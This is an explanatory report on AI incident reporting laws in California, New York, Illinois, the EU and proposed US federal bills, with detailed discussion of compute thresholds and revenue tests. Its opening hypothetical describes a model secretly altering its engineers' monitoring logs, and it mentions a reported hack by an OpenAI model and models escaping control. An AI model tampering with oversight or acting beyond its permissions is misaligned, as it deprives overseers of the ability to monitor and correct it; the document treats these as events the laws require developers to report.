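# AI incident reporting laws: which models they cover, what must be reported, and how federal law treats state rules

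## What an AI incident reporting law does, and where such laws stand

An AI incident reporting law requires developers of certain AI models to tell a government body when something dangerous happens, or nearly happens, with one of those models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted such laws. The United States Congress has not, although its members have written several competing bills since June 2026. Most of these laws and bills cover the few companies that build the largest general-purpose models. The companies usually have other duties too, such as publishing safety plans and, in Illinois, hiring outside auditors.

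### An incident and its report

Suppose engineers at a California company find that their newest model, which colleagues already use in-house to write software, has been altering the logs they use to monitor it and hiding the changes. No test was set up to provoke this, and the engineers conclude that it makes a catastrophe materially more likely. California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), treats such deception as a "critical safety incident" that the company must report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the reporting process in its analysis of the bill.

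The company must file a report with the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, within 15 days of the discovery. The report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of the model. The office must review the report. The office or the state attorney general may pass it on after weighing the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The public cannot obtain it because the law exempts these reports from the state's Public Records Act. From January 1, 2027, the office must also send the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If the engineers had found an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have had only 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

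A House bill proposed in July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The proposal followed a hack by an OpenAI model that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The hack also led Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, to seek new legal language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Whether a developer must report such a hack depends on the wording of the law. California's loss-of-control category requires death or bodily injury, so a hack that hurt nobody would have to fit some other category.

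### What reports are for, and what they leave undone

The most immediate use of a report is to warn people outside the company who can act on it. The California committee described the state's mechanism as a way to see that severe events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner". A June 2026 bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would go further by giving the Secretary of Commerce 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The Secretary could also share reports with law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

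Reports can also help developers learn from each other's incidents. A developer that finds a weakness in its safeguards has little commercial reason to tell its rivals, who may have the same weakness. An office that receives reports from every developer can notice when several share a problem. The current texts serve this purpose less well than the first. California's yearly summary may show that one kind of incident is becoming common, but aggregation removes the technical detail an engineer needs. The AI Incident Reporting Act lets Commerce use a report to prevent a risk to public safety but does not require anyone to alert other developers.

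A longer-term purpose is to gather evidence for later rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. On this view, a legislature should find out what goes wrong before deciding what to forbid. SB 53 provides for some of this by requiring California's Department of Technology to review recent evidence each year, starting by January 1, 2027, and advise the legislature on whether the law still covers the right models and developers.

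But reporting an incident does not by itself stop a model. The California committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" and pointed out that it sets no particular standard of safety, only requiring developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. In a letter to Senate leaders, published in September by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute argued that transparency will keep falling short unless Congress pairs it with binding federal standards. The coalition also complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, which is an argument for compulsory reporting. Bailey and the coalition could both be right, since Bailey is writing about where to begin and the coalition about what is needed after the summer's incidents.

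A reporting duty also depends on what the developer notices, and engineers can't report a model's deception if they don't detect it. If they do detect it but management doesn't report it, the government needs another source of information. SB 53 therefore protects employees who work on safety risks when they take serious concerns to the attorney general, though legislators removed contractors from that protection before the bill passed. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give the Secretary of Commerce power to demand records and compel testimony.

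### Terms that recur in the statutes

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Drafters write these totals as powers of ten, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The models behind well-known chatbots are examples. The state laws and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, define a frontier model as a foundation model whose training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also meet a revenue or spending test that differs from law to law.

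A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Someone who steals a copy and has enough hardware can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so the lists of reportable events include the theft of weights as well as misbehavior by the model.

These statutes define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, by one of a few listed means. SB 53 lists three: a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a model committing cyberattacks or certain serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, and a model escaping control. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives as examples the design of new biological weapons and large attacks on power grids or financial systems.

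Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can write a clause that names the state rules it means to displace, and much of the political fight over AI concerns the wording of that clause. A federal law can set a minimum that states may exceed, called a floor, or bar states from requiring more than it does, called a ceiling. States can also preempt the rules of their own local governments, as California's SB 53 does for local regulation of frontier models.

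### The choices a drafter has to make

Every incident reporting law answers the same seven questions, whether or not its drafters argued over each of them.

- Whom does the law cover? The state laws begin from training compute. The AI Incident Reporting Act leaves the Secretary of Commerce to set "capability or other thresholds" by regulation.
- What must the developer report? A law can stop at actual harm, or extend to deceptive behavior, near misses and newly discovered capabilities.
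- What starts the clock? In California it is the discovery of the incident. In the FRONTIER Act it is the moment when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.
- Who receives the report? California uses its emergency office, and the federal bills use the Department of Commerce.
- How does the government protect the report? Exemption from public-records law is common. The AI Incident Reporting Act would also keep reports out of court cases against the developers that file them.
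- What is the penalty for failing to report? The American texts rely on civil fines.
- How does the law fit with other law? A federal act may displace state rules or leave them standing, and a state may accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own.

The answers depend on one another. A short deadline is a small burden on a company if the law covers only thefts and injuries, but a much larger one if it also covers every worrying capability that a tester finds, because someone must judge each finding before the deadline. A broad definition of an incident also requires companies to disclose facts that could embarrass them or help a plaintiff, so it gives drafters more reason to restrict how others may use the reports.

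### The laws in force or enacted

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a working group. Its final report, published in June 2025, became the basis for SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. To answer opponents of SB 53, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). The state is still working out how to apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that the choices California makes at this stage will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

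New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law on December 19, 2025, on the condition that the legislature amend it. The original text differed markedly from California's SB 53 in its definitions, duties and penalties. *The new frontier*, by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes how a January 2026 amendment, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March, brought the act close to SB 53. Among the remaining differences, New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident while California gives them 15 days, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank.

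In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It also has a 72-hour deadline, and it requires an independent third party to audit each large developer's safety practices, a duty that Dunne (2026) found in no other American jurisdiction. Dunne suspects that the three states coordinated, with California supplying disclosure, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit. The laws' common definitions are consistent with this, though states also copy one another without any plan. A large developer now faces three statutes with much the same scope. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that they could become a de facto national standard, but warns that a federal executive order, EO 14365, may expose some state laws to challenge. More states may follow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic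 and International Studies (CSIS), lists a Michigan bill among others that are also based on published safety frameworks.

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on August 2, 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. These duties also apply to American companies that offer their models in the EU.

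### The federal bills

No federal AI incident reporting bill had become law by December 5, 2026. The bills follow a dispute over states' authority to regulate AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget package, so supporters of preemption had to seek a narrower version.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a federal reporting duty close to California's in the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered its release on June 4 as a discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. The draft also included independent verification of developers' safety work, notice of layoffs caused by AI, and a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate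 the development of AI models. FPF judged that this bar would most affect the statutes the draft borrowed from.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in the House on June 25, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill went to committee. It is short and covers only reporting. It requires no published safety plans or audits, and it has no clause preempting state rules on AI development. The bill would require developers to disclose "reportable activity", which includes dangerous capabilities as well as events.

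Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, with Trahan among five original cosponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the Great American AI Act. It would place reporting under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and scale other duties to the developer's size. The sponsors aim to avoid a patchwork of state regulation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In August, Subramanyam was pressing for a September markup, where a committee would amend the bill and vote on it.

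Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a broader text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reported on September 14 that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. In the letter from ARI two days later, the coalition asked the Senate to set a strong floor for states to build on instead of overriding their laws.

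The newest House proposals are in line with the coalition's position. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. It includes incident reporting, and Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A discussion draft followed on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan has also released a revised FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. In the Senate, Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to have a license to release advanced models.

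Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) observed in *The strongest AI bills yet* on December 4 that none of these three proposals preempts stronger state laws, and called this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The shift may be smaller than it looks, because Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three, and Obernolte, who led the earlier push for national uniformity, was still in talks with Trahan. The bills also have little time to pass. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them in the next one, which Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control.

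## Setting a threshold by training compute

The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act all set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations of training compute. New York's original RAISE Act used a similar threshold but also set a $100 million minimum for the cost of the computing, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models that learn from the output of a larger one. The 2026 amendment dropped both provisions and adopted California's language.

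### Estimating a model's training compute

For the networks behind today's chatbots, engineers commonly use a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Parameters are the model's weights, and the active ones are those used to process any one token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. The model performs about two operations to process the token, a multiplication and an addition, and the training software performs about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

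Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations. This is 4 percent below the threshold of 10^26, so the law does not treat the model as a frontier model. The developer then improves the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts mathematics and programming problems, software grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. If this takes another 10^25 operations, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26 and the law treats the model as a frontier model.

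Suppose the developer then uses that model to train a smaller one with 7 × 10^10 active parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens. The smaller model's training compute is 8.4 × 10^24, about a twelfth of the threshold. The developer could use ten times that much compute for reinforcement learning afterward and still stay below the threshold.

The formula uses active parameters because many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parts. Hooker (2024) complained in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no policy at the time explained whether to count every expert or only the active ones. A law that counts the operations computers actually perform avoids most of this difficulty. A model with 2 × 10^12 parameters that uses a fifth of them for each token takes about as many operations to train as an ordinary model with 4 ×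 10^11 parameters trained on the same data. Adding up the operations performed in each expert gives the same total.

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. At that speed, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy 53,000 chips for ten weeks. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the developer has to multiply by the fraction of full speed they achieved. The two methods will rarely agree exactly, and California's definition prescribes neither. Heim and Koessler thought the choice of method unimportant because the compute behind leading models was growing about fourfold each year. The choice may matter little for the industry as a whole, but a company with an estimate of 9.6 ×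 10^25, just under 10^26, would want to know which method the state accepts.

### Which computing counts

Under the state definitions reprinted on the California Department of Technology's web page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized set of data. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same rule but uses the term "substantial modification", which the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the bill defines elsewhere as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. That definition is poorly suited to counting compute, because releasing weights takes no training compute. The bill directs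 the new Under Secretary to issue criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days, and those criteria could fix the problem.

Heim and Koessler had advised legislators to count only the first large training run. Fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to a model's compute, and at most about 14 percent in the general-purpose models they knew of. They also worried that companies would have to measure compute again, and perhaps report again, every time someone fine-tuned a model. The states chose to count later training too. This suits current practice better, since reinforcement learning is now a large part of how developers make models reason. But a model can then cross the threshold months after its release, so a developer near the threshold has to keep a running total for each model.

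Even the term "reinforcement learning" is ambiguous. The model first generates attempts, using about two operations per parameter per token, and the developer then trains it on some of them, using about six. If the developer in the example trains on only a tenth of the generated text, generation accounts for 77 percent of the 10^25 operations. A developer that left out generation would add only 2.3 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 9.8 × 10^25, and conclude that it had no frontier model. The phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning more naturally covers both steps, but nobody has yet settled the question.

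A developer can be covered before training ends. California's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started to train a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day of training. However, the law defines a frontier model in the past tense, as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If the model begins to deceive the company a quarter of the way through that run, the company could argue that the incident does not yet involve a frontier model.

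The rules are weakest when one company modifies another's model. Suppose the developer of the 9.6 × 10^25 model publishes its weights, and a second company downloads them and adds 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The modified model exceeds the 10^26 threshold because the count includes the original training run. But neither company has itself used more than 10^26 operations, and California's definition of a frontier developer depends on what "the person" has used. On the plainest reading, no one has a duty to report incidents involving this frontier model. The FRONTIER Act omits the words about what a person has used or intends to use, so the government could argue somewhat more easily that the first company's computing counts toward the second company's total.

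California's vetoed SB 1047 had a separate rule for such cases. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have produced a new covered model, according to *SB 1047*, a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The rule would not have reached the second company in the example, because the model it started from was below the threshold. But it would have reached a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model with 4 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 does not reach that company, because its own computing falls short of 10^26 operations.

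One kind of computing missing from the American counting rules is the production of synthetic data, text that one model writes to train another. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes this in the total, as Heim and Koessler point out, but the American definitions don't mention it. If the larger model in the example wrote all 2 × 10^13 tokens for the smaller one, it performed about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice as many as the smaller model's own training took. Adding them would bring the distilled model's total to 2.4 × 10^25. That is still far below 10^26, so the omission doesn't change this model's status in the United States, though it would matter under the EU's presumption at 10^25.

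A model also uses computing power when people run it, which engineers call inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold laws and found that none imposes any duty tied to inference. A model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters performs about 8 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. A thousand attempts at a hard problem, each 100,000 tokens long, would take about 8 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of what the model's training required. But those attempts may solve a problem that a single attempt would not.

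### The debate in 2024

Heim and Koessler, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that training compute is the best available first filter. Models trained with more compute make smaller errors when they predict text, a pattern known as a scaling law. Models that make smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, either because someone misuses them or because more people depend on them. These correlations are all loose, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

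Compute makes up for this in convenience. A developer knows the figure before it releases a model and can estimate it before training starts, because a run on tens of thousands of chips has to be planned. A cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. A compute threshold is also hard to cheat. A company might lower its score on a benchmark without making its model any safer, but if it cuts compute and keeps its methods the same, it gets a weaker model. Setting the threshold high spares small organizations, since Heim and Koessler estimate that renting hardware costs about $70 million for a 10^26 run, compared with $7 million for 10^25.

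They thought that test results, rather than compute, should determine which safeguards the law requires a developer to adopt to protect the public. In their scheme, crossing the compute threshold triggers duties such as notifying the government, reporting serious incidents and testing the model. They argued that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and easier to reverse its consequences should be.

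Hooker concluded that the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main evidence was that small models kept overtaking large ones. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 easily outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39 percent to about 77 percent in two years. Better data, fine-tuning and distillation explained much of the gain. These comparisons somewhat overstate her point because they use the number of parameters. Developers often train small models on far more text, so by the formula above, the gap in training compute is narrower than the gap in size.

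Hooker's example from biology is harder to answer. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The model xTrimoPGLM exceeded that threshold sixfold but did not appear to pose a different order of risk from earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences under half of the training data. The order's general threshold was 10^26 operations. No deployed model had reached it when Hooker wrote, and she found no official justification for choosing that number.

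Both sides agreed that compute is a poor measure of danger. They disagreed about what else a law could use to identify models early, and about how much harm a poor measure does. The harm depends on the duty. If a reporting law covers a harmless model, the developer must watch for incidents but will have few or none to report, whereas if it misses a dangerous model, the government may hear nothing until people are hurt. Heim and Koessler's principle that stricter duties call for higher thresholds also implies that lighter duties call for lower ones, so incident reporting could justify a lower threshold than audits would. The American texts nevertheless use one compute threshold for all their duties and adjust the heavier duties by company size.

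### How the arguments have held up

The working group behind SB 53 knew about these objections. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), described useful thresholds as pragmatic compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what a regulator can measure. Since then, some of Hooker's objections have become stronger, while others apply less to incident reporting than to other kinds of regulation.

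Efficiency is the clearest case, because researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* cites a historical pattern in which efficiency doubles every 16 months. If that continued, a capability that required 10^26 operations when SB 53 took effect would require about 1.25 × 10^25 four years later, and a developer could reach it with a model far below the threshold. The law would still cover older, less efficient models that had crossed the threshold but were no more capable. Heim and Koessler expected this and thought regulators could correct for it by adjusting the threshold, so their defense of using compute depends heavily on whether the law allows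 adjustments.

Reasoning models raise a different problem because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so their performance depends partly on compute used at inference. A few weeks after OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argued that the technique undermined thresholds based on training compute. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. That hundredfold saving is illustrative, and the actual saving will vary greatly by task. Heim and Koessler had predicted that improvements after the main training run would not let a model skip several generations, partly because some of these improvements work better on larger models.

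The reasoning approach may make the leading companies' models more likely to be covered, since the American rules count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason. Smaller developers' models are the ones that might escape coverage, because these developers can start from another developer's published weights, add a modest amount of training, and use a lot of compute for inference.

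Distillation is the clearest example of how a compute threshold can miss capable models. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that a student model can be nearly as capable as its teacher and still fall below the threshold. When a large company distills its own frontier model, the state already knows about the company, but the company doesn't have to report what the smaller model does. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) notes that the law encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving their other foundation models. If engineers caught the distilled model altering their monitoring logs, they could lawfully choose not to tell the Office of Emergency Services. A company that distilled someone else's model and had never trained a frontier model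 of its own would have no reporting duties.

California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have addressed part of this problem by covering distilled models directly. When New York adopted California's language instead, it gained uniformity but gave up the only American provision aimed at this gap.

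Hooker's observation that no deployed model met the 10^26 threshold was about the models of 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave median forecasts, as of April 2025, that 81 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028 and 165 would exceed 10^25. Companies often keep the training compute of their leading models secret, so even a count of existing models relies on outside estimates. The paper expects more new models to pass each threshold every year than the year before, and warns that governments could struggle to supervise them all. An incident reporting law should put less strain on governments, because one company may own a dozen of the 81 models, and the office that receives its reports needs staff in proportion to the number of incidents rather than the number of models.

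The claim that outsiders can check the figure has also weakened somewhat. Cloud companies can confirm what their customers use, but some of the largest developers own their data centers and so act as their own provider. Hooker noted that when many participants train a model together on their own machines, the total may be impossible to trace. Compute is still no worse in this respect than a capability test, which outsiders can't run without access to the model. But a regulator that suspects a company of undercounting would probably need the company's own records.

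On this evidence, a threshold of 10^26 is good at identifying the companies that build the largest models but less good at separating dangerous models from harmless ones. Each gain in efficiency makes it worse at separating them, so the procedure for changing the threshold is very important.

### Changing the number

The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute threshold by regulation, but not lower it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) likewise describes a power to "increase" the thresholds. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. A change would take effect at least 180 days after publication and would apply only to later obligations.

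The Under Secretary can raise the threshold but not lower it, which conflicts with the bill's standard for setting it. The bill tells the Under Secretary to set the threshold where it best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, and to consider advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Suppose tests showed in 2029 that new methods had made models of 3 × 10^25 operations as dangerous as the frontier models of 2026. Meeting the standard would then require a lower threshold, but Congress would have to pass another law to set one. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an August 2026 critique on the forum LessWrong, also notes the missing power to lower the threshold and doubts that the office would have the resources or expertise for its work.

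There are reasonable arguments for the power to raise a threshold over time, but none of them requires a ban on lowering it. Heim and Koessler observed that cheaper hardware brings smaller companies over a fixed threshold, even though the models above it are no more dangerous than before. Efficiency gains can have a similar effect because they put any given level of capability within reach of more developers, and Heim and Koessler called this a regulatory dilemma. Another reason to raise the threshold would be if researchers learned that models of a certain size are harmless. Companies also value the assurance that an official cannot suddenly extend the law to them. Without such a ban, Congress could still protect small companies in other ways, such as a revenue test, and could allow a reduction only after a published finding of risk and a long notice period.

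California's legislature can raise or lower the 10^26 threshold, but only by passing a bill. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators replaced that power with yearly advice from the Department of Technology, which accepted public input for its first report until June 1, 2026.

The statute also gives the department a different target from the federal bill's. The department's recommendations should keep the definition of a frontier model applied to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", whatever their level of risk. As the largest training runs grow, that target will tend to raise the compute threshold. A model that would have been at the frontier in 2026 could fall outside the law a few years later without having become any safer. The department must also prefer definitions that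 are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know early whether the law applies. Heim and Koessler found nearly the same advantages in compute, so these criteria favor keeping some kind of compute threshold over replacing it with a capability test.

The department must also align its recommendations with a definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and the Under Secretary later raised the threshold to 10^27, the department would have to consider recommending the same threshold for California.

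The Great American AI Act, the June draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, was closer to California's approach. According to FPF, it would have required the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, to recommend each year whether to update the key definitions, beginning by January 1, 2028. The FRONTIER Act, the July bill, lets an official change the threshold without waiting for Congress, but only in one direction.

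Some proposals would make the threshold adjust automatically. Hooker suggested setting it at a percentile of the models released in a given year and using an index of several measures instead of compute alone. Heim and Koessler mentioned a threshold at one-tenth of the training compute of the largest existing model. Under either rule, the legislature would not have to keep updating the number, but a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on what its competitors were doing, often in secret. A percentile would also cover roughly the same share of models every year, even if models in general became more or less dangerous.

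A fixed number that an agency can revise avoids that uncertainty. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a common arrangement in which Congress writes a general definition and an agency issues a more detailed one that it can update. The agency's version can clarify the statute but generally can't override it. The agency could settle counting questions that the present texts leave open, such as whether generated attempts count toward reinforcement learning compute and who is responsible for a model that two companies trained in turn. It could both raise and lower the threshold only if Congress authorized this in the statute.

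## Adding tests of revenue and spending

The high cost of training once seemed enough to keep small companies below a compute threshold, as *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, pointed out. As hardware gets cheaper, cost protects small companies less. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

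Legislators have therefore added tests of the company's size. In the SB 53 findings on AGORA, California's legislature cited "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Size tests also put the expensive duties on the companies with the most money and staff. Caputo (2025) similarly argued that compute-based rules let regulators keep the burden on the big companies best able to bear it.

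### The states' revenue test

California treats a frontier developer as large if the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same test. New York originally defined large developers by their computing, but switched to California's revenue figure in the 2026 amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. Its amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to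 Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Illinois act takes effect the same day, but many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

All three states require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. Every frontier developer must also publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file ownership details and pay a share of the cost of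 administering the law, and Illinois requires them to be audited.

Smaller developers must report incidents, but the revenue test weakens that duty. A large developer's framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A smaller developer must report an incident it discovers, but none of the three acts requires it to have a procedure for discovering one. All three acts also fine only large developers for failing to report. A frontier developer with $400 million in yearly revenue that concealed an incident would break the law but face no fine under the acts. In California and Illinois, safety employees with whistleblower protection could still tell the attorney general.

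Sparing small companies an annual audit is reasonable, because an audit is expensive even if nothing goes wrong. The exemption from fines is harder to defend, because a company can avoid a fine by filing a short report.

### The federal tests

The Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft, would have counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in gross revenue, according to FPF. A company with less would have had no duty to report incidents, however large its models. FPF found that the draft defined a large frontier developer in broadly the same way as the state laws do.

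The FRONTIER Act dropped the revenue test for entry. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, every frontier developer must report incidents, and the government can seek fines from any of them. The $50 million figure is now part of the definition of a large frontier developer, which must have had both of the following over the preceding 36 months:

- more than $50 million in gross revenue
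- at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending

A developer qualifies as a very large frontier developer only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same 36-month period. That period moves forward on the first day of every month. Both figures include the developer's affiliates. Spending includes the cost of developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it.

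Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor each year, register with the Department of Commerce and submit regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Very large developers would also have to hire a government-licensed organization to assess whether their safety measures are adequate. The Secretary's power to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk would apply to frontier developers of every size.

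The gap between the federal and California revenue thresholds is larger than it looks, because the federal figures cover three years instead of one. A company with steady revenue meets California's test at $1.5 billion over 36 months, thirty times the FRONTIER Act's figure for a large developer. But California doesn't consider spending, so a retailer with $50 billion in yearly sales that trained one frontier model and spent $300 million on AI in three years would be a large developer there but not under the FRONTIER Act.

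### Three companies under both laws

Suppose three companies have each trained a frontier model. None has affiliates, and each earns and spends at a steady rate.

| Company | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | California | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $20 million | $3 billion | Not large | Not large |
| Birch | $200 million | $2 billion | Not large | Large |
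| Cedar | $6 billion | $12 billion | Large | Very large |

Cedar earns about $2 billion a year, four times California's threshold, and meets both federal tests for a very large developer. Birch's $200 million in revenue would fall below California's threshold even if it had all come in the last calendar year. Under the FRONTIER Act, Birch is a large developer because it exceeds the lower thresholds for both revenue and spending.

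Alder is a research company funded by its investors, whose money does not count as revenue. It spends three times the FRONTIER Act's minimum for a large developer but does not meet the revenue test. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of rental costs, Alder's $3 billion would pay for more than forty runs of 10^26 operations. Both laws require Alder to report incidents, but neither requires it to publish a safety framework, and California's sets no fine for Alder if it fails to report. Under the June draft, Alder would not have had to report incidents.

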